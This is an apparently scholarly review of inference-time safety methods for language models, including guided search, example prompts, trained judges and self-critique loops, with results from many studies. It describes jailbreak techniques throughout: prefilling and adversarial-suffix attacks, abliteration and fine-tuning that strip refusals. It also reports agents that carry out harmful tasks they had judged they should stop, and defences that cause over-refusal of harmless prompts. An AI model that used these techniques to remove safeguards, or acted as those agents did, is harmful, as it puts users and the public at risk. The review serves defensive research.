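Suppose the proposals for the burglary request are "First, pick a house" with probability 0.6, "You will need" with 0.3 and "I can't help" with 0.1. The search tries the most probable one first. If the model rates it as harmful, its v drops to −1 and its total to −0.4, while the second proposal's total is 0.6 and the refusal's is 0.2. If the model also rates the second as harmful, the refusal has the highest total, at 0.28. If the model then rates the refusal favourably, its total rises to 1.17, far above the others, and the search keeps returning to it.

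In this example, the search selects the refusal after three judgements, whereas sampling whole answers would take ten draws on average to produce a refusal. The search succeeds only if the refusal is among the proposals and the model judges all three stretches correctly.

### What the model's own judgement was worth

Li and colleagues ran RAIN on sensitive questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and GPT-4 classified each answer as harmful or harmless. For LLaMA 30B, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, the share of harmless answers rose from 82% to 97% with no loss of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback achieved a comparable result on the same model. Generation with RAIN took about four times as long as normal.

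Smaller models gained much less. On two GPT-Neo models, an older family with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, RAIN did no better than ordinary decoding. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler scaffold, in which the model wrote 500 answers and then picked the one it judged best, and they measured how often each model's verdicts agreed with GPT-4's:

| Model | Harmless, one sample | Harmless, best of 500 | Harmless, RAIN | Accuracy as judge |
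|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

Accuracy was 60% for LLaMA 13B, 84% for LLaMA 65B and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B.

The 500 samples made no difference to LLaMA 7B. Li and colleagues suggest that the space of possible answers is too large to search by random sampling, but that doesn't fit the numbers well. Even if only one in a hundred answers to a question is harmless, 500 samples will include a harmless one more than 99% of the time. For most questions, the samples almost certainly included harmless answers that the model failed to pick out.

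The formula for accepted responses predicts this. If a judge is right 52% of the time on both harmful and harmless answers, it passes 52% of the harmless ones and 48% of the harmful ones. That multiplies the odds of a harmless answer by only 1.08 and would raise LLaMA 7B from 64.4% harmless answers to about 66%. A judge that is right 81% of the time multiplies the odds by 4.3, which would raise LLaMA 30B from 82% to about 95%. But accuracy is a crude measure, because if 82% of the answers being judged were harmless, a judge that called everything harmless would be 82% accurate and useless. LLaMA 30B's judgements were clearly better than that, since selecting by them improved its answers.

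RAIN's five-point gain on LLaMA 7B is harder to explain with such a weak judge. Averaging many judgements of related texts may turn a small edge into a larger one. The gain may also be partly noise. The percentages in the table are all multiples of 1/202, which suggests about 200 test questions. The gain would then be ten answers, or roughly one standard error. The gain on LLaMA 30B would be thirty answers, which is too many to explain by chance.

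How well a model judges its own output may also depend more on the task than on the model's size. When the goal was a positive film review, RAIN raised LLaMA 7B's success rate from 62% to 82%, perhaps because a small model can recognise a positive review more reliably than a harmful answer.

How far this counts as overriding training depends on how the models behaved without RAIN. LLaMA 30B had no safety training, yet over 80% of its ordinary answers were harmless, so on most questions RAIN only had to preserve what the model already did. The questions were also mild. LLaMA-2 7B gave harmful answers to 19% of them, whereas pretrained-only Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests that Qi and colleagues used. RAIN removed most of LLaMA 30B's harmful answers, but the average doesn't show how rare harmless alternatives were on those questions.

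GPT-4's grading seems a smaller problem. Ten human raters judged LLaMA-2 13B's responses harmless 89.5% of the time without RAIN and 96.6% with it. GPT-4's figures were slightly higher, at 91.1% and 98.3%, but the gain was about 7 percentage points in both cases.

A harder test used Vicuna, a family of LLaMA models further trained on ChatGPT conversations. The attack added to each harmful request a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to make the particular model comply. RAIN cut the attack success rate from 86% to 72% at 7 billion parameters, from 83% to 38% at 13 billion and from 94% to 19% at 33 billion. The largest model was the most vulnerable without RAIN and the safest with it, so the search could still work when the model rarely produced safe output under attack. However, Vicuna had learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, and refusals may still have been fairly probable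 alternatives to the compliant openings that the attack produced. The attack also targeted ordinary decoding, and Li and colleagues make no claim about attackers who optimise against RAIN itself.

### Showing a pretrained-only model how to answer

URIAL, the prompting method from Lin and colleagues, uses a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and no search. The prompt describes a helpful and responsible assistant, in text adapted from the system prompt for Llama 2's chat version, and then gives three questions with example answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the last question expresses sympathy for the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests other ways to handle the dispute.

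ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. With a plain question-and-answer template, pretrained-only Llama 2 scored 1.57 at 7 billion parameters and 1.50 at 70 billion. URIAL raised these scores to 4.29 and 4.96. Both tuned chat versions scored 5.00. Mistral 7B scored 4.92 with URIAL, higher than its instruction-tuned version, which scored 4.75.

Plain examples did far less for Llama 2 7B, whose safety score was 1.97 with ordinary question-and-answer pairs and 2.17 with pairs retrieved to match each new request. Using eight URIAL examples instead of three, including another on safety, raised the score to 4.97 but made the answers somewhat less helpful. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.88 with the description and only the renewable energy example, so it could handle harmful requests well without first seeing an example of one.

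Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, removed parts of the URIAL prompt one at a time and had GPT-4o score the answers of pretrained-only Llama 2 models to 100 harmful requests:

| What the prompt contains besides the request | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Layout that separates question from answer | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
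| Layout and description of the assistant | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| Layout and examples | 4.75 | 4.81 | 4.97 |
| All three | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

The layout by itself made the models less safe, because without it they often produced repetitive or meaningless text, which is harmless. The layout got them to answer the question, and the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness on ordinary requests rose from 1.61 to 2.68 while its safety fell. A written description of good conduct worked much better on the largest model than on the smallest, but examples nearly closed that gap.

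In RAIN, LLaMA-2 7B was barely better than chance at judging whether an answer was harmful. Yet these scores show that, with a few examples in its context, the same model handled most harmful requests safely and still answered ordinary ones well, so it almost certainly had some way of telling them apart. A small model that evaluates itself poorly may therefore have learned the difference but be unable to use it when asked directly. However, ordinary questions are easy to tell from openly malicious ones, and neither study focused on borderline cases, such as the homeowner asking how burglars get in.

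Later work was less favourable to URIAL as a general replacement for tuning. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of two-turn conversations scored out of ten in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). Pretrained-only Llama 3 70B with URIAL averaged 6.40, against 8.74 for the tuned version. Pretrained-only GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the tuned GPT-4 scored about 9 on both. Only two pretrained-only models matched their tuned versions on the first turn, and both came from model families that Lin and colleagues had originally tested.

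The decoding settings also account for some of URIAL's success. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, a pretrained-only Mistral model scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples, close to its 7.00 with URIAL. Two-turn examples partly fixed the weakness on second turns, raising Llama 3.1 8B's score there from 5.31 to 6.44. Zhao and colleagues measured general quality, not safety, so their results don't show whether refusals also weaken as a conversation goes on.

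### Search with a trained judge

A small classifier trained to recognise harm can score the output in place of the model itself. *Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Llama Guard 3 1B, a safety classifier from Meta, to guide the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B under a prefilling attack, in which someone writes the first words of a harmful answer, such as "Step 1: Prepare the content:", and the model continues from there. This attack is the reverse of the forced apology, and it gets past the opening tokens, where most safety training has its effect.

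Standard search methods did worse than best-of-N for the same amount of computation. With a budget of about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, best-of-N lowered the attack success rate to around 50%. The rate was about 70% with beam search and about 80% with Monte Carlo tree search, which tests branches by looking ahead, much as RAIN does.

Judging unfinished answers saves samples, as the earlier result showed, but each branch also needs a call to the judge. Even a small judge uses a lot of computation when a search calls it at every step, whereas best-of-N calls it only once per answer. Increasing the number of continuations that beam search considered at each point from two to four cut the attack success rate from 78% to 56%, but raised the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations.

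Qiu and colleagues reduced the cost by changing what the judge computes. An ordinary judge reads a text and returns one score, so comparing fifty possible next tokens takes fifty calls. Their judge returns a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary, in a single call. They made it by further training Llama Guard on four million token-level safety scores that the original classifier had produced. The search then works as follows:

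1. Keep N partial answers.
2. For each one, list the most probable next tokens that together hold 80% of the underlying model's probability.
3. Score all of them with one call to the judge, and rule out any token that never appeared in the judge's training data, because its score would be arbitrary.
4. Keep the N best extensions and repeat.

The search also saves computation by storing the work on shared openings once. All the methods in the main comparison had the same computing budget, enough for best-of-N with 32 samples:

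| Method | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Ai2 Refusals and HEx-PHI are sets of harmful requests. The improvement over best-of-N is large, but two in five attacks on HEx-PHI still succeeded. Keeping more partial answers during the search lowered the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, with diminishing returns. The rate was 82.7% with one partial answer, 49.7% with 16, 38.2% with 32 and 33.6% with 64.

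Step 2 makes Saffron-1 depend heavily on the underlying model. If a refusal would have to start with a token outside the top 80%, the search can't choose that token, however highly the judge would score it. Llama 3 8B had already learned to refuse, so the search could often still reach a refusal after a harmful opening. This might be possible less often with a pretrained-only model, but Qiu and colleagues did not test one.

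The answers were also at most 32 tokens long, which is enough to show whether a model changes course but not whether it later changes back. The refusals in Qiu and colleagues' examples vary more than those of a model trained specifically to resist prefilling, which began 77% of its refusals with "I cannot fulfill your request". Some refusals in the examples also offer help, such as pointing a suicidal user to a crisis line. These are case studies, so they show that such a search can produce good responses but not how often it does.

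In a more recent comparison, safety fine-tuning still outperformed selection by a trained judge. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a best-of-N method whose judge subtracts a calibrated harm penalty from a helpfulness score. On 1,024 test prompts graded by trained reward and cost models, the method was more helpful than one safety-tuned model and about as harmless. Grading by GPT-4o-mini produced broadly similar rankings, and the fine-tuned models balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the inference-time methods did.

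### Letting the judge propose words

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, try to get around the limit that poor coverage puts on selection. Their method, GGRO, uses the judge to suggest tokens as well as score them.

The program intervenes where the underlying model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty at each position by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. The safety tests used a threshold of 1.5, roughly the entropy of a choice among four or five equally likely tokens. At positions that aren't uncertain, the model uses greedy decoding.

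When the entropy passes the threshold, the program has the reward model score the segment just written and computes the gradient of that score, which estimates how the score would change if the segment began with a different token. The program puts the most promising token there, and the underlying model rewrites the rest of the segment from it. After up to eight attempts, the program keeps the version with the highest score. The inserted token can be one that the underlying model would almost never have generated, but that model still writes everything that follows it.

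Lin and Zhang tested GGRO on HEx-PHI with responses forced to begin "Sure, I can help with that." For Llama 3.1 8B, GGRO cut the attack success rate from 54.0% to 26.2%, while best-of-N with 64 samples cut it to 34.3%. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, tested on the first 100 requests, GGRO cut the rate from 25% to 11%, and best-of-N cut it to 14%. Both models had already been instruction-tuned.

Llama 3.1 8B refused 6.0% of a set of harmless requests without any scaffold and 3.6% with GGRO, so the gain did not come from refusing more. Best-of-N did better still, at 0.4%. Some of the remaining refusals were odd, such as declining to give Minnie Mouse's home address for privacy reasons.

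The best evidence that the judge's suggestions matter is a comparison in which removing them raised the attack success rate from 26% to 38%. Without them, the underlying model proposed all the segments itself and the reward model only chose among them. The inserted tokens therefore led the model to safe continuations that it had not found by sampling. In the full method, nearly one token in ten was inserted. Raising the entropy threshold to 2.0 cut this to about 6%, and the attack success rate went back up to 38%.

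On Llama 3.2 3B, with a smaller and weaker reward model, GGRO reduced attack success only from 67.8% to 59.4%, and best-of-N reduced it only to 65.9%. About a third of this model's ordinary answers were safe, so 64 samples should often have included a safe one, unless the safe answers were concentrated on a few requests. This suggests that the poor results were due at least partly to the reward model. But Lin and Zhang changed both models at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a weak reward model from that of a weak underlying model. A poor reward model harms a gradient-based method in two ways, by proposing bad tokens and then failing to reject the results.

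*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes an earlier gradient method that gives the judge more control. It adjusts the token scores of a whole draft, then samples a new text from them. In Lin and Zhang's tests, it reduced attack success on Llama 3.1 8B to 42.2%, but the texts were often incoherent. It scored 7.34 out of ten for helpful and harmless answers, compared with 8.03 for the model with no scaffold. The method has the underlying model tidy up the text afterwards, so the result depends on that model again.

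### Models without safety training

RAIN originally tested whether a model that had only been pretrained could make itself safe. Recent work on guided decoding mostly does not test this, because it uses separately trained judges and often starts from tuned models. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* did include versions of Llama 3 without instruction tuning, but an outside reward model steered them. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) compared guided search methods on Alpaca-7B, which had instruction tuning but no safety training, and on Beaver-7B, which had both. On both models, its method achieved higher reward and lower safety cost than best-of-N and beam search. This is some evidence that guided search can help without prior safety training, but an outside judge again supplied the knowledge of harm.

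Maini and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining. A standard model completed unsafe prompts harmfully 44% of the time, compared with 11% for a model whose pretraining data they had designed for safety. They also tried SafeBeam, a beam search guided by the model's own predictions of harm. These predictions use a special marker for harmful text that the model learned during pretraining, so SafeBeam relies on training for the self-judgement that RAIN tried to get from a prompt.

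## Self-critique and revision across different models

A self-critique loop can produce a safe answer even when the model is unlikely to give one from the prompt alone, but only if the model identifies its first answer as harmful and then writes a better one.

### A way of making training data

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used self-critique and revision to make training data. They started with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful but not to be harmless. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. A program then prompted it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its response, and the model wrote that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The program next prompted it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the new version advised strongly against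 the hack.

Each round used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. These principles and some worked examples made up the "constitution". The researchers included the examples partly because the model sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts. They then fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained on a mix of the revisions and ordinary helpful answers, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The finished model gives the revised kind of answer without running the loop when a user asks a question.

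Bai and colleagues also found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Harmlessness scores from a separate preference model kept rising through all four revisions, while helpfulness scores fell. The critique improved the revisions of smaller models but made no noticeable difference for larger ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques but still produced less harmful revisions. In a large model, the instruction to remove harmful content probably accounts for most of the reduction in harm.

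A small model's revisions may be too poor to train on. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3 8B and reported that harmlessness improved by 40% and helpfulness fell by 9%. The model also showed signs of collapse, the degradation that can occur when a model trains on its own output. The paper recommends having a stronger model check the revisions before they are used for training.

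### Four small models with their refusals suppressed

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, had models critique and revise their own answers at inference time, without training on the results. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and the 8-billion-parameter R1-Llama. DeepSeek made R1-Llama by training a pretrained-only Llama 3.1 on the output of its reasoning model R1. All four models had instruction tuning.

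Models that refuse harmful requests straight away leave a critique nothing to correct. Chacón Menke and Phan therefore first suppressed refusals by "abliteration", an edit to the weights that removes one direction of internal activity linked to refusing. They then gave each model 90 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with 15 from each of six categories. Each request went through three steps:

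1. Answer. The model responds as a helpful assistant.
2. Critique. The model rereads the question and its answer, now in the role of an ethical evaluator. It says whether the answer is harmful, describes the changes needed and recommends refusing if necessary.
3. Revise. The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique. The prompt tells it to decline politely, with an explanation, if the question itself is harmful.

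The two Llama-based models improved most. R1-Llama gave no harmful revised answers in several categories, although with 15 requests per category, a true rate as high as 18% could still produce that result. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less. They often failed to identify harmful content, and some of their critiques included suggestions for improving a harmful answer.

Llama 3.1's result was also far from safe. Chacón Menke and Phan give standard deviations of 31.60% for R1-Llama and 49.02% for Llama 3.1. For yes-or-no outcomes on 90 requests, those figures correspond to a 10/80 split for R1-Llama and a 35/55 split for Llama 3.1. Most likely, 10 of R1-Llama's revised answers and at least 35 of Llama 3.1's were still harmful.

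### Noticing harm and acting on it

Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 failed mostly because their critiques did not identify the harm. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm, but its revisions added warnings and kept the harmful content. R1-Llama failed in both ways.

Failing to detect harm and failing to rewrite a harmful answer safely need different remedies. Let d be the chance that the critique flags a harmful answer and r the chance that the rewrite is then safe. The loop corrects a share d × r of harmful answers, leaving aside any that the rewrite happens to fix without a flag. A model with d = 0.95 and r = 0.6 corrects 57%. If the builder instead returns a fallback refusal whenever the critique flags harm, the scaffold stops 95% of harmful answers, but the user no longer gets a thoughtful reply.

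For a model with d = 0.3 and r = 0.95, the same change raises the share only from 28.5% to 30%. That model needs a better judge, or a prompt that improves its judgements.

### Architecture or preparation

Chacón Menke and Phan suggest that the loop's effectiveness may depend on model architecture. All four models are transformers of broadly similar design, however, and the families also differ in their training data and methods. The edit that suppressed refusals did not affect them equally either. These are some of the scores before and after it, in percent:

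| Test | Llama 3.1 | R1-Llama | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 60.2 → 59.4 | 56.8 → 56.2 | 73.7 → 71.8 | 73.7 → 53.7 |
| Truthfulness | 54.0 → 52.8 | 51.7 → 51.2 | 54.9 → 48.8 | 55.9 → 46.3 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 → 74.9 | 65.9 → 62.9 | 84.2 → 85.4 | 83.7 → 74.5 |
| Illegal activities (multiple choice) | 86.0 → 83.8 | 77.8 → 77.4 | 88.6 → 81.3 | 89.8 → 82.1 |

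Qwen2.5 lost 20 points on commonsense morality, which left it close to the 50% expected from guessing. Chacón Menke and Phan found that the edited model almost always replied "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong, though it could still pick out harmful situations in a multiple-choice test. A model that answers this way would do badly at a critique that starts by asking whether an answer is harmful, so the editing may have caused the detection failure that the experiment measured.

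Damage of this kind doesn't explain Gemma 2 as well. It lost only two points on commonsense morality and still scored higher than either Llama-based model, although it lost more on truthfulness and illegal activities. But Gemma 2, unlike the other models, wrote its critiques without the instruction to act as an ethical evaluator, because it has no built-in support for system prompts and putting the instruction in the user's message had made its answers more harmful. Neither explanation fits R1-Llama well, since it corrected itself best despite the lowest score of the four on illegal activities after the edit. Choosing the right option in a test seems to be weak evidence that a model will apply the same knowledge in a critique.

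The edit may also have left Llama 3.1 with more of its refusals. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a similar edit reduced refusals of harmful requests to zero in a Qwen model but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. If something like that happened here, the loop had more remaining refusal behavior to draw on in Llama.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, provide a better test, because they undid the safety training of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful answers, used reinforcement learning to reward another for complying with harmful requests, and suppressed refusals in a third. All the copies then gave harmful answers almost every time. The researchers next added an instruction to reflect on safety standards before answering. This is simpler than a critique of a finished answer,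 but it also relies on the model's own judgement. On a scale where 5 is the most harmful, the average scores changed as follows:

| Preparation | Qwen2.5, before and after the instruction | Llama 3.1, before and after the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5.00 → 1.00 | 5.00 → 2.70 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

Architecture can't explain the differences among the Qwen results, because the same network with the same instruction became either completely safe or hardly any safer. Qwen improved more than Llama after reinforcement learning but less after fine-tuning, so neither family always responds better.

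Kabir and Tiganj's explanation is that reinforcement learning left the models' judgement of harm intact. The copies trained this way still rated harmful requests as policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse, whereas the fine-tuned copies largely stopped doing so. This explanation fits Qwen well but not the fine-tuned Llama, whose harm score fell by 2.4 points even though its explicit judgements had collapsed. Fine-tuning had also cut that model's school mathematics score from 76.9% to 2.4%, so some of its "safer" answers may just have been less coherent.

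With refusals suppressed, Llama again improved more than Qwen, as in Chacón Menke and Phan's experiment. This time the edit lowered both models' commonsense morality scores by about the same amount, 3.9 points for Llama and 4.2 for Qwen. But Qwen's explicit judgements of harmful requests got worse, while Llama's stayed near the top of the scale, so damage to the judgement of harm in particular is still a plausible explanation for Qwen's smaller improvement. Small differences on the morality test probably shouldn't count for much, since the unedited Llama 3.1 scored 60.2 in one study and 70.8 in the other on the same benchmark with the same evaluation software.

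Existing evidence only partly explains how suppressing refusals could weaken a critique. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that simple classifiers could still read moral content with perfect accuracy from the internal states of three models edited to suppress refusals. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) ran a test closer to a critique, inserting harmful text into a model's answer and asking the model whether it had intended to write it. Models normally claimed inserted text as intended less often than their own text, but suppressing refusals almost eliminated this difference in all six models tested. Removing a random direction also reduced the difference in the smaller models, in one of them by about as much. A model may therefore retain its knowledge of harm after the edit but become worse at using it to assess its own output.

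### Restoring a disposition or creating one

Chacón Menke and Phan's models had learned to refuse before the edit, so a polite refusal in the last step may come from that earlier training. Their results can't show that a self-critique loop produces safe behaviour in a model that never learned it. Bai and colleagues' starting model is a better example, because its human feedback had rewarded only helpfulness. It could still write harmless revisions when asked, so it must have learned much of what it needed from ordinary text.

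Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, tested a pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection, checks an answer while the model is still writing it. After every 32 tokens, the program appends a sentence saying that the text so far "is", and compares the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmful" is more likely, the program returns to the last point that passed a check and samples again, or produces a safe fallback. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

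| Set of requests | No checks | One check | Checks to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 89.4 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| AdvBench | 96.2 | 16.8 | 16.2 |
| MaliciousInstructions | 92.3 | 31.0 | 24.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 90.3 | 31.0 | 27.0 |

One check produced most of the improvement, so this pretrained-only model could often recognise harm in its own first few words. The older LLaMA 7B did much worse in RAIN, where its judgements of harm were close to chance. The newer model's scores for summarising everyday conversations stayed the same, so the checks weren't rejecting everything. But such conversations are easy to distinguish from burglary instructions, and the figures don't separate useful replies from fallbacks.

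The method was less effective against requests disguised as language games. When checks continued to the end, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 still gave harmful answers to 46% of them, and Qwen2.5 7B to 85%. Requests disguised as code still succeeded against the same Llama model 60% of the time. As Phan and colleagues acknowledge, the method can act only on what the underlying model identifies as harmful. Oddly, the pretrained-only Llama's rate of harmful answers on the language games fell to 1.3%, far below that of either tuned model. It may classify unusual text as harmful more readily, which would help here but could lead to more errors on unusual harmless requests.

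### What an instruction to revise changes inside the model

Several studies have examined the internal workings of models during "moral self-correction". This is usually a simpler procedure without a written critique, in which the program tells the model to be unbiased or to make its text less toxic. The tests are also milder than HarmBench. One common benchmark, BBQ, contains questions that invite a stereotype when the right answer is that nobody can tell. In another, RealToxicityPrompts, the model continues sentences that may be offensive.

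Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, argue that self-correction is superficial. They gave Mistral 7B, a model without safety training, up to five rounds of instructions on questions about bias and up to ten on toxic text. The instructions improved its answers on every benchmark. They also measured how closely the model's internal states resembled toxic or biased text, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. On toxic text, the values in the later layers ranged from about 0.98 to 1.03. On the bias questions, the attention layers, which relate words to one another, became less biased, but the feed-forward layers, which many researchers think store knowledge, ended up more biased than without any instruction.

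The model's rewriting looked superficial too. In 87% of 300 sampled cases it followed a similar path over the rounds, typically keeping the toxic phrase and adding harmless text after it. This is much the same failure as when Llama 3.1 adds warnings to harmful answers. In one case, the model kept the words "a bunch of cowards" in a news sentence about a footballer's insult and added that she had since apologised, though the sentence was reporting the insult and the model could hardly have removed it without changing the story.

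The internal measurements are harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues put the correct answer into the instruction in one test, accuracy rose from about 0.63 to 1.00, but the internal signs of bias did not disappear. If the measure can stay high while every answer is right, a small change in it doesn't show that a correction is shallow. They also report that correction works best when the right answer already ranks high, which would fit the role of coverage in best-of-N. But the differences are small. The right answer's average rank was 2.46 in successful cases and 2.79 in failures for questions about age, and 2.68 and 2.73 for questions about religion.

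In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that revising an answer changes a model's internal state in a way that clearly affects behaviour. They tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters and measured the average shift in internal state between a first answer and its revision. They compared this shift with a "steering vector", the average difference between the model's internal states on toxic and non-toxic text, or on moral and immoral actions. The shift was similar in direction to the steering vector, much more so than random vectors or the shift caused by an instruction to be concise. The similarity remained when the steering vector was computed from a different collection of texts.

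The researchers then added the shift directly to the models' internal states, with no instruction to revise in the prompt. On toxic text, this lowered toxicity in all six models by more than the strongest written instruction did, so the shift can cause the change in behaviour.

This conflicts with the claim that almost nothing changes inside the model, but much less with the measurements behind that claim. An internal state represents grammar, topic and much else besides toxicity, so a shift that is small compared with the whole state can still decide which words come next. Liu and colleagues measured how toxic the whole state looked. Lee and colleagues measured the direction in which it moved and tested what that movement did, which tells us more about why instructions work.

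The same mechanism can also make a model's output worse. When Qwen2.5 7B was told to be offensive, its average toxicity rose from 0.02 to 0.78 after one round. When it was told to violate a social norm, the average moral score of its proposed actions fell from 0.88 to 0.09. The effect of a loop therefore depends heavily on who writes the instruction, and an instruction can steer a model even if the model hasn't detected a problem.

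### Correcting an answer without recognising the problem

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested that possibility with Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and R1-Llama. They compared a plain instruction to be unbiased, the instruction with step-by-step reasoning, and feedback from a larger DeepSeek model that did not reveal the answer. Mistral's accuracy on questions about age was 0.586 without correction, 0.870 with the instruction, 0.993 with reasoning added and 0.988 with outside feedback. On questions about disability, the corresponding figures were 0.694, 0.881, 0.976 and 0.987.

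The researchers then tested whether the models recognised what they had corrected. On BBQ, the model had to name the group that the question stereotyped. For four of the six kinds of bias tested, Mistral did this worse with the correction dialogue in its context than without it. On toxic text, it had to choose the less toxic of two responses it had written. Its accuracy was below the share of responses that correction had made less toxic, so it must have improved some responses without recognising which version was better.

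That supports separating detection from revision, and it shows that a model that revises well does not necessarily judge well. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The two responses came from random rounds of the same dialogue, and Mistral's average toxicity was only about 0.05 even before correction, so many pairs must have been nearly tied.

The conclusion that models cannot use outside feedback effectively also seems too strong. Removing the feedback from the context hardly changed the internal signals that Liu and colleagues measured on toxic text. Yet with feedback, the average toxicity of the answers fell from 0.053 to 0.022, compared with 0.043 for the plain instruction. Combining feedback with reasoning gave 0.029, and the model tended to follow its own earlier reasoning when the two conflicted. Developers who use an outside critic may therefore get better results if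 they leave the model's earlier reasoning out of the context.

### What more rounds can add

The improvement from repeated rounds of self-correction levels off quickly. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran up to ten rounds on six tasks, using an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B for four and GPT-4 for the two that involved images. Performance generally settled after the first round on multiple-choice questions, and toxicity in written text settled within about six. They link this to falling uncertainty. As the rounds continue, the model's answers to the same prompt vary less in meaning, until another instruction changes them little.

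Lee and colleagues' measurements show the same pattern. These are average toxicity scores for continuations of toxic sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.167 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.231 | 0.218 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.330 | 0.311 |

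In all six models, the first round of critique and revision produced between 83% and 94% of the total improvement. The models approached very different levels of toxicity. Given the same instructions, LFM2 began slightly less toxic than the smaller Qwen model but ended considerably more toxic.

Answers can converge while still harmful, because convergence means only that they stop changing. Suppose a model never notices the harm in 30% of its harmful answers, and each round of revision fixes 80% of the other answers that are still harmful. The share still harmful is 44% after one round, 33% after two and 31% after three, and it never falls below 30%. Extra rounds give the model another chance to fix harm it has noticed, but they do little if it keeps misjudging the same answers as harmless. In one of the convergence study's tasks, the model judged whether a response to an attack was harmful,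 and its accuracy did not improve after the first round.

More rounds can also make answers less useful. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, helpfulness scores fell over successive revisions. Convergence also doesn't protect the result from later instructions. Liu and colleagues inserted instructions to be immoral in the second, fifth and eighth rounds, and the model's internal state became more toxic each time, despite the earlier moral instructions. They call the effect of moral instructions "irreversible", but it lasts only until someone gives the opposite instruction. A scaffold should therefore run its final revision after the user's last message and let the user's text control that revision as little as possible.

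### Newer models and trained revision

Both kinds of failure appear in models tested in 2026. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) examined assistants that interpret images from the user's point of view, and tested whether they understood the harm separately from whether they refused. In seven open models, most unsafe responses came from harm that the model had not recognised. The models were especially likely to miss risks to the users themselves. A critique by the same model would probably miss many of these cases too.

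*SEAM* (2026) found nearly the opposite in agents that operate a computer. When the researchers showed the agents the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed, those with step-by-step reasoning answered "stop" for 90–97% of harmful tasks and for only 9–15% of matching harmless ones. While acting, the agents still carried out 18–51% of the harmful tasks, and they had answered "stop" to 81–89% of those. A separate check before the final click could catch many of these, as long as the program enforces the verdict instead of leaving the agent to act on it.

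*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared defences on harmless prompts and found that models often refused under one that has them examine their own output. Some prompting methods gave such different results across models that knowing which defence was used was not enough to predict over-refusal. A self-critique loop that lets one model answer a homeowner's question about how burglars get in may therefore lead another to refuse it.

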